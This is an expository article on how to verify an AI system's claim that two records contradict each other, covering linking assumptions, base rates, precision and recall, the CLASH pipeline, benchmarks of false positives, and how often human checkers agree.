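# Verifying an AI's claim that two records contradict each other

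## What it means for two records to contradict each other

Two passages contradict each other if they cannot both be true or, where they are rules, if nobody can obey both. Auditors, lawyers and editors report contradictions as part of their work, and AI systems now report them too, in contracts, policy manuals, log files and encyclopedias. A language model can compare two documents and report a contradiction within seconds, but a person may need minutes or hours to check whether the report is right.

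In an invented example, a control-room log contains the line "Valve 12 closed 09:10", and an inspection sheet from the same day has the entry "Valve 12 open at 11:30". An AI system with access to both documents reports that they contradict each other. The report looks sound from those two entries, but further down, the log has a 10:45 entry, "V12 reopened for flushing". An operator closed the valve, somebody reopened it, and the inspector then found it open, so neither document contains a mistake.

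### The parts of a claim

The AI's report relied on two passages, either of which it could have misquoted. It also relied on linking assumptions, the unstated premises needed to conclude that the two passages conflict. Finally, it assumed that no other passage in the records shows how both can be true. The 10:45 line is such a resolving passage, so it refutes the claim.

Most linking assumptions are versions of provisos that Aristotle attached to the law of non-contradiction. In the translation used in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contradiction* (2006), the same thing cannot hold and not hold simultaneously "of the same thing and in the same respect", and Aristotle left room for further specifications. If any proviso is not met, the valve records may not contradict each other. A plant with two units may have a Valve 12 in each. The control-room clock may run on universal time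 and the inspector's watch on local time. On an inspection sheet, "open" sometimes means that the inspection item still needs a signature, not that the valve is open. A log line such as "all valves closed" may cover only one building.

The two entries describe moments 140 minutes apart, so they conflict only if the reader assumes that a closed valve stays closed until something opens it. Researchers in logic-based AI call this default the common sense law of inertia. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* explains it as the assumption that an action does not change a given property unless there is evidence to the contrary. Comparisons of dated records constantly rely on this default, and it is usually a good one. But its exceptions cannot all be listed in advance, so conclusions based on it are less secure than theorems. Here the 10:45 line overturns the conclusion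 that the entries conflict, which a new premise could never do in classical logic. Studying only the two original passages would not have revealed this exception.

Ritter, Downey and colleagues (2008), in *It's a Contradiction—No, it's Not*, put the same structure into symbols. Let T and H be the two statements and K a body of background knowledge. Sometimes T alone implies that H is false, as when one sentence negates the other. In the remaining cases T and H are perfectly compatible by themselves, and the conflict appears only when K joins them:

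(K ∧ T) ⊨ ¬H  or  (K ∧ H) ⊨ ¬T

The sign ⊨ means "logically implies", ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not". For the valve, T is the 09:10 entry and H is the 11:30 entry. The derivation fails unless K contains at least these premises: both entries concern the same valve, both times come from clocks that agree, "open" and "closed" exclude each other, and nobody moved the valve between the two entries.

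Ritter and colleagues use Mozart's birthplace as an example. "Mozart was born in Salzburg" contradicts "Mozart was born in Vienna" only if both sentences refer to the same Mozart, a person has one birthplace, and neither city is inside the other. If the second sentence said "Austria" instead of "Vienna", the last premise would fail because Salzburg is in Austria. If both sentences said "visited" instead of "was born in", the second premise would fail because a person can visit more than one city. Ritter and colleagues collected 8,844 pairs of statements from the web that appeared to conflict in this way, read them by hand, and found that 110 (1.2%) were genuine contradictions.

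### Strict and loose definitions

In the strict logical sense, two statements contradict each other if they cannot both be true. Traditional logic distinguishes two kinds of such pairs. "Valve 12 is closed" and "Valve 12 is not closed" are contradictories, so exactly one of them is true. "Valve 12 is fully closed" and "Valve 12 is fully open" are contraries, which cannot both be true but can both be false, as when the valve is half open. Conflicts between real records are often contraries, since two people writing independently rarely produce exact negations of each other.

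Marie-Catherine de Marneffe, Anna Rafferty and Christopher Manning, in *Finding contradictions in text* (2008), thought the strict definition too narrow for ordinary prose and proposed a looser one, under which two sentences contradict each other if they are extremely unlikely to be true together. "Sally sold a boat to John" and "John sold a boat to Sally" are contradictory under the looser definition but not the strict one, because each could have sold a boat to the other. The looser definition is closer to how people read, but what counts as "extremely unlikely" depends on what the reader knows. An outsider sees a conflict between the two valve entries, while an operator who has seen crews flush that line every morning will find nothing odd in them.

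De Marneffe, Rafferty and Manning also required that the two sentences concern the same event. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) illustrates why with two sentences, one reporting that a boat sank in the Pacific and the other that a boat sank in the Atlantic. These conflict only if they describe the same sinking. The paper also explains why neither always assuming a shared event nor never assuming one works. Without the assumption, only sweeping universal statements can contradict each other. But if it is always made, a sentence about Ruth Bader Ginsburg's appointment to the US Supreme Court contradicts a sentence about having a sandwich for lunch, since one event cannot be both.

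They avoided this problem by fixing the event in advance. They gave crowdworkers the caption of a photograph and asked for another caption that would definitely be false of the same photograph. This produced a large and useful collection of sentence pairs for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one text supports, contradicts or leaves open another. But every label assumes that both sentences describe the same event. For example, all five annotators marked a sentence about a race car starting up before a crowd as contradicting one about a man driving down a lonely road. That label is reasonable when both sentences describe one photograph, but hardly reasonable when they come from two different files.

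Nothing guarantees that two records share a subject, so the checker has to find out whether they do. In *On Reference (In-)Determinacy in Natural Language Inference*, Chen, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) labelled 1,143 pairs, each made of a claim and a sentence retrieved from Wikipedia, and needed an extra label, "ambiguous", for 135 of them. In one of these pairs, the claim was that Sabbir Khan made his debut as a director in 2001, and the retrieved sentence said that "he" made his directing debut in 2009. The two conflict if "he" is Khan, but the sentence does not settle who "he" is, so a system that has to answer yes or no will guess.

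### When the passages are rules

Rules aren't true or false in the way log entries are, so they need a different test. *CLASH* (As Sami, Tang and colleagues, 2026) treats two clauses in workplace policies as contradictory if some situation falls within the scope of both and no single course of action satisfies both. By this test, a leave policy for faculty doesn't contradict a stricter one for temporary staff, because no employee falls under both. Two clauses do contradict each other if they give different officials the final decision on the same request.

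Suppose a plant has one rule that Valve 12 must stay closed during inspections and another that operators must open it whenever they flush the line. Both rules are sensible, and operators may follow them for years without trouble. But if somebody flushes the line during an inspection, no operator can obey both. Flushing during an inspection is therefore a witness situation, a concrete case in which the rules conflict. *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (Xie, Pawagi et al., 2026) includes such a situation in its formal definition. Rules can also have resolving passages that tell the operator which one to follow. The next clause may add "except during flushing", or the manual may rank one rule above the other.

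### Differences that are not contradictions

A discrepancy is any visible difference between two records, and many discrepancies are harmless. Some are updates. If last year's manual gives a pressure limit of 8 bar and this year's gives 10, the newer figure has replaced the older one, and the only error would be to keep using the old manual. Others come from rounding. In *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025) found that one article converted the New York subway's 5-cent fare of 1904 to $2 in today's money, while another converted it to $1.70. They did not count this as a contradiction, because the first writer may have rounded up. Still others are differences of opinion. "Inspector A judged the seal sound" and "Inspector B judged it worn" are both true if the two inspectors disagreed. If the names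 are removed, so that one sheet reads "seal sound" and the other "seal worn", the same disagreement looks like a conflict of fact.

None of these boundaries is sharp. If one record gives a city's population as 4.8 million and another gives it as 5 million, the difference may be a contradiction or just rounding, depending on the tolerance. Semnani and colleagues had to write guidelines for their annotators on such cases. Anyone who uses an AI to compare records also has to decide how to treat them, preferably before the AI's reports come in.

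A genuine contradiction shows that at least one record is wrong, but not which one, and if the two statements are contraries, both may be wrong. In Wikipedia's article on the architect Oscar Niemeyer, Semnani and colleagues found the statement that Lúcio Costa was 29 in 1936. The article on Costa gives his birth date as 27 February 1902, which makes him 33 or 34 that year. At least one of the articles contains an error, and finding it means going back to the original sources. A contradiction also doesn't show what caused the error. If the 10:45 line had not existed, the valve records might still have conflicted because an operator logged the wrong valve, because the inspector filled in the sheet from memory after lunch, or because somebody falsified an entry. The conflict alone is not evidence for falsification over the other two explanations.

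### Precision, recall and base rate

How far an unchecked claim of contradiction can be trusted depends on three quantities. Precision is the share of reported contradictions that are real. Recall is the share of real contradictions that the system reports. The base rate is the share of compared pairs that really conflict. For example, suppose a system compares 1,000 candidate pairs, which are pairs of passages selected for comparison but not yet judged. Ten of the pairs really conflict, and the system reports 40, of which 8 are real. Suppose the same system then compares another 1,000 pairs, half of which conflict, and misses real conflicts and misjudges harmless pairs at the same rates as before.

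| | 10 real conflicts in 1,000 pairs | 500 real conflicts in 1,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 1% | 50% |
| Real conflicts reported | 8 | 400 |
| False reports | 32 | about 16 |
| Recall | 80% | 80% |
| Precision | 20% | about 96% |

The same system will have higher precision on a test set with fewer harmless pairs, because it has fewer chances to flag one by mistake. Ritter and colleagues found that their own program had 62% precision at 19% recall on the natural mix of web statements, but 92% precision at 51% recall on an artificial set in which half the pairs were genuine contradictions. A buyer can therefore infer little from a high score on a balanced test about how the tool will perform on records where conflicts are rare.

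Precision and recall also trade off against each other. Chen and colleagues labelled 1,143 pairs, of which 66 were contradictions. A small model trained on five standard datasets caught 61 of them, but its precision was under 16%, which means it made more than 320 false reports. Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, a much larger model though now several generations old, caught only 39, with a precision of 37%. Newer models miss fewer contradictions and make fewer false reports, but they don't change the base rate of contradictions, which depends on the records and on how someone chose the pairs.

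Recall is hard to measure because it requires knowing what the system missed. Sami and colleagues avoided this problem by planting 100 contradictions of their own in a set of policies. Semnani and colleagues worked with real text, so they could not do this. Their system flagged 44 of 700 randomly chosen Wikipedia facts and people confirmed 23, a precision of about 52%. Because the system may have missed others, the resulting estimate that 3.3% of facts conflict with something else in Wikipedia is only a lower bound.

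Those confirmations take human time. In the same project, annotators who already had the relevant evidence averaged 6.5 minutes per fact. In experiments by As Sami and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 judged 490 candidate pairs in 73 seconds. At the annotators' pace, a person would need about 53 hours for 490 items. The comparison is rough because the tasks differ, but any fair comparison would still show a large gap.

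Checking a claim that two records contradict each other takes longer than making it, partly because of reading speed and partly because the bare claim leaves out its assumptions. The checker has to work out what those assumptions are, test each one, and then search for a resolving passage that may not exist. The log entry at 10:45 is enough to refute the claim here, but confirming such a claim requires looking everywhere an entry like that could be. Had the AI said it was assuming nobody moved Valve 12 between 09:10 and 11:30, the checker would have known to read those 140 minutes of the log and would have found the 10:45 entry. We therefore need to explain why a claim of contradiction is so much easier to make than to check, and what an AI could be required to include in the claim to make checking easier.

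## How AI systems search for contradictions, and why many claims are false

The valve example began with the two entries already side by side, but in a real archive a system has to find them first. A collection of n passages contains n(n−1)/2 pairs, so doubling the collection roughly quadruples the number of pairs to check. To test their system, CLASH, As Sami and colleagues used local-government personnel policies containing 1,755 clauses, which form 1,539,135 pairs. At the speed GPT-5.1 reached in their experiments, it would need about 64 hours to judge every pair.

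Comparing documents in pairs misses some conflicts. *Contradiction Detection in RAG Systems* (Gokul, Tenneti and Nakkiran, 2025) calls a contradiction conditional if two documents are compatible until a third makes them incompatible. Suppose a roster puts an operator in the control room all morning, and an inspection sheet puts the same operator beside Valve 12 at 11:30. These conflict only once a site plan shows the valve two kilometres from the control room. Twenty documents make 190 pairs but 1,140 triples, and most systems don't check triples.

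One shortcut is to give a model a whole document and ask it to list the contradictions. When As Sami and colleagues tried this with Mistral-Large and Llama-4-Maverick, one policy at a time, the models found over 90% of the contradictions but made seven to eight false claims for every true one. The comparison did not include GPT-5.1, and a stronger model might well do better. Longer texts also make contradictions harder to find. In *Logic Haystacks*, Sileo (2026) asked models to find the evidence for a contradiction in long, generated texts in simple English, where the irrelevant sentences look just like the relevant ones. Performance was already breaking down at 128 sentences, which is shorter than many staff handbooks.

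### How CLASH narrows the search

CLASH runs a quick search for pairs of clauses that might contradict each other, then a slower check of each pair. It begins by splitting every policy into clauses at sentence boundaries. Many clauses are too vague to compare on their own. For example, "The supervisor shall approve all requests" could be about leave, overtime or purchasing. A language model therefore writes one sentence of context, such as that the rule covers vacation leave, and CLASH puts it in front of the clause. The model writes this sentence from a summary of the document and the two clauses before and after.

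An embedding model then converts each clause, with its context sentence, into a list of 768 numbers. Texts on similar subjects get similar numbers, so the system can quickly retrieve the 50 nearest neighbours of any clause. But nearness in subject is a poor guide to conflict. A rule against taking leave in one's last two weeks may have dozens of neighbours about leave, and the one clause that permits it may be far down the list. To move that clause up, a language model invents a contradiction, here a rule allowing leave in the last two weeks, and CLASH scores each neighbour x by its similarity to both the original clause c and the invented clause h:

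score(x) = ½ cos(c, x) + ½ cos(h, x)

Here cos is the cosine similarity of two embeddings, which is higher when they are more alike. CLASH keeps the 25 neighbours with the highest scores. On the local-government policies, this reranking put a correct clause among the first 20 results for 88% of contradictions, up from 81%.

After removing duplicates, CLASH has about 31,000 pairs left, a fiftieth of the original number. GPT-5 mini, a small, cheap model, screens them in batches, with instructions to keep any that might conflict. This leaves 490 candidate pairs, including 92 of the 100 contradictions the researchers planted, and later steps cannot recover the other eight.

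Finally, a stronger model judges each candidate separately, using both clauses and the five clauses on either side of each. The surrounding text matters because policies often state a rule in one clause and its exception in the next. Given only the two clauses, GPT-5.1 confirmed 81 planted contradictions and made 29 false claims. With the surrounding text, it confirmed 76 and made 5 false claims, so precision rose from 74% to 94% and recall fell from 81% to 76%.

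Recall fell because GPT-5.1 rejected 16 planted contradictions that had survived the screening, usually on the grounds that the two clauses governed different situations. This matters for checking too, because extra text can resolve an apparent conflict but can also be used to explain away a real one. When As Sami and colleagues widened Llama-4-Maverick's window from one clause on either side to ten, its recall fell from 76% to 62%. They also built an agent that could search the policies while judging a pair. Its best F1, a score that combines precision and recall, was .69, compared with .84 for the model with the fixed window.

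A window of five clauses works well for policies, where exceptions tend to sit beside their rules. It would work less well for the valve log, because a busy control room might record forty entries between 09:10 and 10:45, which would put the line about reopening the valve far outside the window.

The figure of five false claims also depends on a counting rule. Retrieval sometimes matches a planted clause with an unrelated real clause, and As Sami and colleagues did not count these pairs as false positives. The rule excluded 184 of the 490 candidates. It has some justification, since an organisation using the system would have no planted clauses in its files, but it may also hide some ordinary mistakes.

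Older systems used a classifier trained on sentence pairs like those of Bowman and colleagues to decide whether two sentences contradicted each other. On 52 non-disclosure agreements, one such classifier found 212 contradictions and made 664 false claims. On the policies, it missed nearly all conflicts over deadlines or who has authority, because it processed each pair of sentences without the rest of the document. *LegalWiz* (Mantravadi, Dalmia and colleagues, 2025) used an intermediate design in which a similarity filter chose the pairs, a classifier scored them and GPT-4o judged the ones that remained.

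### Five real contradictions

Besides planted contradictions, As Sami and colleagues looked for ones that nobody had planted, and confirmed five by hand. Three were in the regulations of the University of South Florida. One policy requires people to report discrimination on the Equal Opportunity Report Form, and another requires the Equal Opportunity Compliance Inquiry Form for the same report. One regulation denies employees without permanent status any right to file a grievance about their dismissal, while another lets them file one about the wrongful application of a regulation. The third conflict is within a single regulation, which requires employees to be in pay status to get any pay rise but guarantees people returning from unpaid leave the mandatory rises they missed.

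The other two were in the US Defense Department's civilian personnel manual. Two volumes require different performance ratings for a bonus, and two others differ on whether military spouses or people on a re-employment list come first in hiring.

These examples are not equally strong. The grievance rules have a clear witness situation, an employee without permanent status whose dismissal breaches a regulation. The two forms are more doubtful, since a careful employee could file both, or they may be one form with two names. Still, the examples show that the method works on text its designers didn't write. Such conflicts can also be rare. The 2,449 clauses taken from the Defense Department manual make about three million pairs, but a vote by four models and a manual check reduced 30 candidates to 2 confirmed contradictions.

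### The arithmetic of rare conflicts

When conflicts are rare, even an accurate system can make mostly false claims. Suppose a system compares 10,000 pairs of records, of which 10 really conflict. With 90% recall, it reports 9 of those 10. With a 1% false alarm rate, it also wrongly reports about 100 of the 9,990 pairs that don't conflict. A person checking all of these roughly 109 reports would find only 9 correct, a precision of about 8%.

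Reducing the false alarm rate to 0.1% leaves about 10 false claims beside the 9 true ones, and precision rises to about 47%. Raising recall to 100% instead would add a single true claim and leave precision at about 9%. In general, with base rate b, recall r and false alarm rate f,

precision = rb / (rb + f(1 − b))

Suppose a share b of the pairs contradict, and a system finds a share r of those but wrongly flags a share f of the harmless pairs. When b is small, at least half of the system's claims are correct only if f is no larger than about r × b. If the Defense Department manual contains only the two known contradictions, a system that wrongly flagged one harmless pair in 100,000 would make about 30 false claims while finding them.

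This is why CLASH works in stages. The planted contradictions make up about one in 15,000 of all pairs, one in 330 of the retrieved pairs and one in five of the candidates, so the base rate is much higher for the final model than it would be on the whole collection. But the harmless pairs that survive the earlier stages are the ones that look most like contradictions. In the university's regulations, pairs of rules for different groups of employees made up 15% of the retrieved pairs and 20% of the candidates, although such rules cannot conflict. A false alarm rate measured on ordinary pairs is therefore likely to understate the rate at the last stage.

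AI systems score much lower on unaltered documents than on tests with planted contradictions. Aryal, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Traditional Privacy Policy Analysis Tools Against LLMs*, gave ten real privacy policies, including those of TikTok, WhatsApp and Instagram, to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They tested each model once with a simple prompt and once with a detailed one. Together the models reported about 120 contradictions, and two of the researchers accepted 18. Precision ranged from 9% to 26%. The researchers counted borderline cases as false, so a more lenient reader would have accepted more. An older rule-based tool, PolicyLint, reported five contradictions in the same policies, all of them false.

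The models also reported mostly different contradictions. Of the 18 that the researchers accepted, 15 were each reported by only one of the four combinations of model and prompt. Running several combinations therefore finds more contradictions, but it also produces more false claims.

### Why a request for contradictions tends to produce some

Some false claims arise because the prompt doesn't define a contradiction. The simple prompt in the privacy study had no definition, and GPT-5.2 reported 44 contradictions, of which 4 were real. With the detailed prompt, which included a definition, the model reported 19, of which 5 were real. One of the claims that the definition eliminated concerned WhatsApp, whose policy names an Irish company as the service provider for European users and a US company as the address for privacy questions. The two names are a discrepancy, and little in the simple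 prompt ruled it out.

A prompt can also suggest the answer. In the CLASH experiments, the prompt for the final verdict said that an earlier stage had flagged the pairs of clauses as likely contradictions, and asked the model to reject the false ones. Phi-4, a small model from Microsoft, rejected none in either set of policies when it was given only the two clauses. When it was also given the surrounding text, its false claims on the local-government policies fell from 214 to 9.

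Stating a number of errors in a prompt strongly affects how many a model reports. In *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection*, Yang (2026) asked six models to proofread 123 short passages, each containing three to seven language errors. Some prompts overstated the number of errors by two, and others understated it by two. The GPT and Claude models reported 3.3 to 3.7 more errors with the high count than with the low one, close to the full difference of four. In one passage with four errors, GPT-4o found one real error when it was given no count. When told there were six, it reported the same error and added five false ones, four of which were nonexistent spaces before punctuation marks. Proofreading is a different task from finding contradictions, but a request for "the ten most serious contradictions" also gives the model a number.

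Not all models share this tendency. When the prompt gave no error count, GPT-5.4 reported about seven errors too many per passage, Claude Haiku 4.5 was nearly right on average, and two Gemini models reported too few. Telling the models that the text had errors, without giving a number, changed their counts only slightly. Yang measured the results against a single annotator's corrections, so a second proofreader might have agreed that some of the extra reports were real errors.

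False reports of contradiction also become more common as texts get longer, because each extra statement gives the model another chance to go wrong. In *Conflict-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zahweh, Hasan and Chehab (2026) used GPT-4o mini to compare new passages with a stored one. When a new passage was consistent with the stored one and contained one claim, the model wrongly reported a conflict in 22 of 300 cases. With six claims, it did so in 56. The model was especially error-prone when one text merely failed to settle what the other asserted. When given a claim and a piece of evidence, it reported a contradiction in 31% of pairs where the evidence was insufficient, compared with 11% where the evidence supported the claim.

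### Tests on consistent documents

The most direct way to measure this tendency is to ask for contradictions where there are none. NC Bench's *Codex Red Herring (False Positive Detection)* gives a model a passage of fantasy fiction and a "codex", a list of facts about its characters, places and objects. The two are consistent, so the right answer is that there are no violations. The test's eight versions use passages of about 520 or 1,590 words and codices of 11 or 51 entries, some more detailed than others.

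In results up to November 2026, the median rate of correct "no violations" answers was 35% with the longer passage and 51 brief entries, but 100% with the same passage and 11 brief entries. Several recent models have largely overcome the problem on texts of this size, though 1,600 words is short compared with a policy manual. Gemini 4 Neon and Claude Haiku 5.5, both with medium reasoning, scored 100% on all eight versions, while GPT-6.1 Sol scored 77% overall. A system that never reported a contradiction would also score 100%, so these scores don't show whether a system can find real contradictions.

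NC Bench (2026) reproduces one run in full that shows how false claims arise. Qwen 3.5 Plus, a model from Alibaba, had instructions to be thorough and find every inconsistency, but to flag only direct contradictions. The model reported that a monk's "ashen eyes" contradicted the codex, which lists "the Eyeless" as one of his names. But the codex doesn't describe his eyes, and the claim depends on the linking assumption that a nickname is literally true. The model also began a claim about a Captain Mettik, concluded in the explanation that the story and the codex agreed, and left the claim in its answer anyway. The required format probably contributed, because it put the quotation and its location before the explanation, so the model made the claim before testing it.

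In earlier tests, models both missed real contradictions and reported false ones. *ContraDoc* (Li, Raheja and Kumar, 2024) tested models on 449 news articles, stories and Wikipedia texts with a planted contradiction and 445 with none. When GPT-4 was asked only whether a document contradicted itself, it caught 8% of the contradictions. When it also had to point to the evidence, it caught 39% and wrongly flagged about 5.5% of the consistent documents. With the second prompt, LLaMA 2 flagged 95% of the contradictory documents but also about 98% of the consistent ones. It pointed to the right sentences in only 14.5% of the cases where it answered yes, so most of its correct answers wouldn't have helped a reader find the contradiction. *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs* (2026) tested GPT-4o on the same collection and found that it wrongly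 flagged about 30% of the consistent documents. Newer models therefore don't automatically make fewer false claims, and the prompt can matter as much as the model.

### Planted and natural contradictions

Most of these recall figures come from contradictions written for the test. Schumann and Marx Gómez (2024), whose review As Sami and colleagues cite, examined 46 studies of conflicts in regulations and found that 87% of the cases were synthetic. Researchers plant contradictions because doing so makes recall easy to measure.

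Sami and colleagues wrote their own contradictions by taking a real clause and changing a number, moving a deadline, reversing an obligation or giving the final decision to a different official. They put the altered clause in the same policy, or reworded it and put it in another. Many recent projects have a language model write the contradictions and then filter its output, which affects the kinds of conflict the test includes. *ContraVis* (2026), a system for reviewing contracts, keeps a generated contradiction only if a sentence-pair classifier already scores it as one, so the test excludes conflicts too subtle for the classifier. In *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (2026), GPT-5.6 edits one of two text snippets that share at least two rare terms, and four GPT-5.6 judges must all accept the result. Natural conflicts don't have to meet either condition.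 For example, two manuals may share no term for the same part because one calls it "V12" and the other calls it "the north isolation valve".

Planted contradictions can also be clumsy, or fail to be contradictions at all. Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Imitation*, inserted 1,164 of them into research papers and asked people to rate 50. The raters found that 34% did not fit coherently with the neighbouring sentences, which could let a model detect them without understanding the conflict. Gokul and colleagues had two experts look at 40 of their three-document contradictions, and the experts saw a conflict in only 17. In the example printed in the paper, the first two documents are word for word identical, so the third cannot make them contradict each other. The test would still mark a model wrong for correctly reporting no conflict there.

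Planted conflicts aren't always easier to find than natural ones. When Mantravadi and colleagues showed people synthetic legal documents, the readers noticed only 43% of the contradictions in them. Planted and natural conflicts differ in ways that a single score doesn't capture.

Zahweh and colleagues found that a model that caught 94% of the contradictions in a standard set of single-sentence pairs caught only 67% of 190 real contradictions between Wikipedia passages. It caught 75% of the explicit Wikipedia contradictions and 54% of those that a reader had to reason to see. In the search stage, the similarity filter lost 16% of the Wikipedia pairs, which were written independently, but only one of 211 conflicting passages in documents that the researchers had made by swapping one answer for another. Together, the filter and the model would have caught about 60% of the real contradictions.

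*eTracer* (2026) describes a system for linking statements to their evidence. Its annotators came across 94 natural contradictions in source documents, and the researchers studied 24 of them closely. Half of those 24 were visible in a single pair of sentences, while the other half required the reader to combine several. *eTracer* also reports that a model trained on isolated pairs of constructed contradictions learned the surface patterns of those constructions and did not perform as well on natural ones.

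Planting contradictions also changes the base rate. The local-government policies contained 100 planted contradictions in about 1.5 million pairs, while the Defense Department manual had 2 confirmed ones in about 3 million, a rate roughly a hundred times lower. CLASH surely missed some, but even if the manual contains ten times as many as were confirmed, contradictions there are still about ten times rarer than in the test. In that case, a system that made one false claim for every true one on the test would make about ten for every true one on the manual, assuming the same recall and false alarm rate.

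## What a person has to do to check a claim, and how often checkers agree

If a system makes ten false claims for every true one, a person has to check eleven claims to find each real contradiction. In the valve example, checking a claim takes six steps. The checker finds both passages, confirms their wording, reads the surrounding text, settles each assumption that links the passages, looks for another passage that resolves the conflict, and decides whether the contradiction is real.

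### The steps of a check

A checker can find the two entries in seconds if the AI's report cites the 09:10 line of the log and the 11:30 entry on the inspection sheet, but has to search both documents if the report only mentions a conflict about Valve 12.

The next step is to compare the wording with the original, because the AI may have worked from a faulty copy. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues built a checker on GPT-5 to look for mistakes in published AI papers. The software that converted one paper to text dropped a square root sign, turning a correct rate of 1/√n into 1/n, so the checker reported an error that wasn't in the paper. The model's explanation made such cases fairly easy to recognise.

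Paraphrases cause similar trouble. Semnani and colleagues built the WikiCollide dataset by having GPT-4o split Wikipedia paragraphs into short, single statements. Annotators checked that each statement matched its paragraph before judging whether it conflicted with anything. This check reduced the set from 1,880 statements to 955.

Then the checker reads the text around each passage. For *When Reviews Disagree* (2026), annotators looked for contradictions between two reviews of the same research paper. They were told to consider each review as a whole, not single sentences, and they could consult the paper about technical details. Context helps models too. When As Sami and colleagues showed GPT-5.1 the neighbouring clauses, its false claims fell from 29 to 5.

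A checker who sees only the extracted statement "Lúcio Costa was 29 years old in 1936" cannot tell that 29 may be someone else's age. The statement comes from a sentence in Wikipedia's article on Oscar Niemeyer that begins "In 1936, at 29, Lúcio Costa was appointed". The annotators took 29 to be Costa's age, which conflicts with his birth date. But Niemeyer was born in December 1907 and turned 29 in 1936, so the writer may have meant Niemeyer's age and put it in the wrong place. In that case, the fault is in the grammar and both dates are right.

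The checker often has to look outside the two records to test a linking assumption. They need a site plan to find out whether the plant has one Valve 12 or two, and they may have to ask someone who fills in the sheets whether "open" describes the valve or an unfinished inspection item.

Names can be particularly misleading. Wikipedia's article on the gunmaker John Browning mentions a Jonathan Browning born in 1859, while another article says the gunsmith Jonathan Browning was born in 1805. The two men shared a trade, but the older one was John's father and the younger one was his half-brother. Semnani and colleagues also found two formulas for the mineral chrysoberyl, Al₂BeO₄ and BeAl₂O₄. A chemist sees at once that both list the same atoms in a different order, but other people would have to look it up.

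Finally, the checker reads the log from 09:10 to 11:30, finds the 10:45 line about reopening the valve and rejects the claim.

### Why refuting a claim is easier than confirming it

A checker can refute a claim that two records contradict each other by finding one passage that reconciles them, but confirming the claim requires being satisfied that no such passage exists in any relevant record. Here, the log's 10:45 line reconciles the records, so the checker can stop after reading it. Without that line, the checker would have to read all 140 minutes of the log and would still not be finished, because the maintenance crew might keep its own notebook.

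Checkers shorten the search by assuming that a record is complete. If operators log every valve movement, a checker needs to search only the 140 minutes of log. Database designers call this the closed-world assumption, meaning that anything not in the record did not happen. It is reasonable for a bank ledger but much less so for a handwritten inspection sheet.

WikiCollide seems at first to have the opposite asymmetry. Semnani and colleagues regard its "inconsistent" labels as firmer than its "consistent" ones, because each comes with a passage that contradicts the fact. Annotators reviewed 21 passages on average before labelling a fact "consistent", but nobody can search the whole encyclopedia to prove that no contradiction exists. The difference arises because the question is whether anything in Wikipedia contradicts the fact, so one passage that really does is enough. A checker still has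 to test whether the passage contradicts the fact, and another passage can always overturn the answer, as the Browning family tree did.

A resolving passage also differs from an explanation that merely could be true. *Explanation Generation for Contradiction Reconciliation with LLMs* (Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas, 2026) gives the example of Cassie, who hates coffee but buys it every day. The two statements are compatible if her job includes fetching coffee for her colleagues. The researchers asked 13 models to invent such explanations for 195 pairs of sentences that a judge model had labelled contradictory. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded for about 62% of the pairs, according to the same judge.

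A checker needs evidence to refute a claimed contradiction, because an explanation could be invented for most of them. The possibility that somebody reopened the valve is a reason to read the log, but only the 10:45 entry shows that somebody did. A checker who finds no such entry, and can't rule one out, has neither confirmed nor refuted the claim. If the review form offers only "real" and "false", the checker has to guess in these cases.

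### Hard to find, easy to verify?

In *On Finding Inconsistencies in Documents* (2025), Lovering, Ebner and colleagues are more optimistic about checking. They argue that even imprecise models can be useful because inconsistencies are often "hard to find but easy to verify". This is true of some of their examples. In one financial document, the text gives the free cash for 2023 as $32,813,163, but the table below it gives $38,813,163. A reader might miss the difference in a long report but would see it immediately if shown the two figures.

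The paper introduces FIND, a test of 375 documents, each with an error that a financial expert inserted. Another 125 documents are for developing systems. The collection includes US labour statistics, credit reports, company filings, bond disclosures and non-fiction books. The median document is about 60 pages long. A model has to list every inconsistency it finds, quote the passages involved and describe the problem.

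GPT-5 found 64% of the inserted errors, the best result in the original study. It found 87% in the labour statistics, which are short, but only 43% in the bond disclosures, the longest documents. A newer model, GPT-5.5, found 76% overall and 60% in the bond disclosures, according to *Can LLMs be trusted to automatically detect inconsistencies within documents?* (2026), an update from Kensho, the company where the researchers work. The update has no new figures for precision or agreement between checkers, so the evidence on how easy the claims are to verify still comes from GPT-5.

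GPT-5 also flagged many inconsistencies that nobody had inserted, in documents that their authors had already checked. Financial experts graded roughly 330 of these claims, covering 25 documents from each of the five sources, and judged 52.5% of them real on average. The share ranged from 42% for company filings to 66% for bond disclosures. Two of the researchers graded 196 claims from 50 computational linguistics papers and judged 136 (69%) real.

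The graders often disagreed about which claims were real. They could mark a claim as real, not an inconsistency, or unsure. Working separately, the financial experts agreed on only 58.8% of the claims, and the two researchers on 67.8%. Both groups then had to discuss their disagreements to reach a verdict on each claim.

Some of that agreement would have happened by luck. If two graders each answered "real" half the time without reading anything, they would still often coincide. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

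κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of items on which the graders agreed, and p_e is the share expected if each grader had assigned verdicts at random, using each verdict as often as they actually did. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. For the financial experts, kappa was 0.31, which implies that p_e was about 40%. Their actual agreement was about 19 percentage points higher than that, out of a possible 60.

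Annotators agreed far more often in *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025), where they reviewed errors that a model had suggested in short summaries of news articles.

| Graders and material | Agreement | Agreement expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial experts, claims about long documents (Lovering and colleagues) | 58.8% | about 40% | 0.31 |
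| Two researchers, claims about research papers (Lovering and colleagues) | 67.8% | about 48% | 0.38 |
| Researchers, errors in short summaries (Peisakhovsky and colleagues) | 88% | about 56% | 0.73 |

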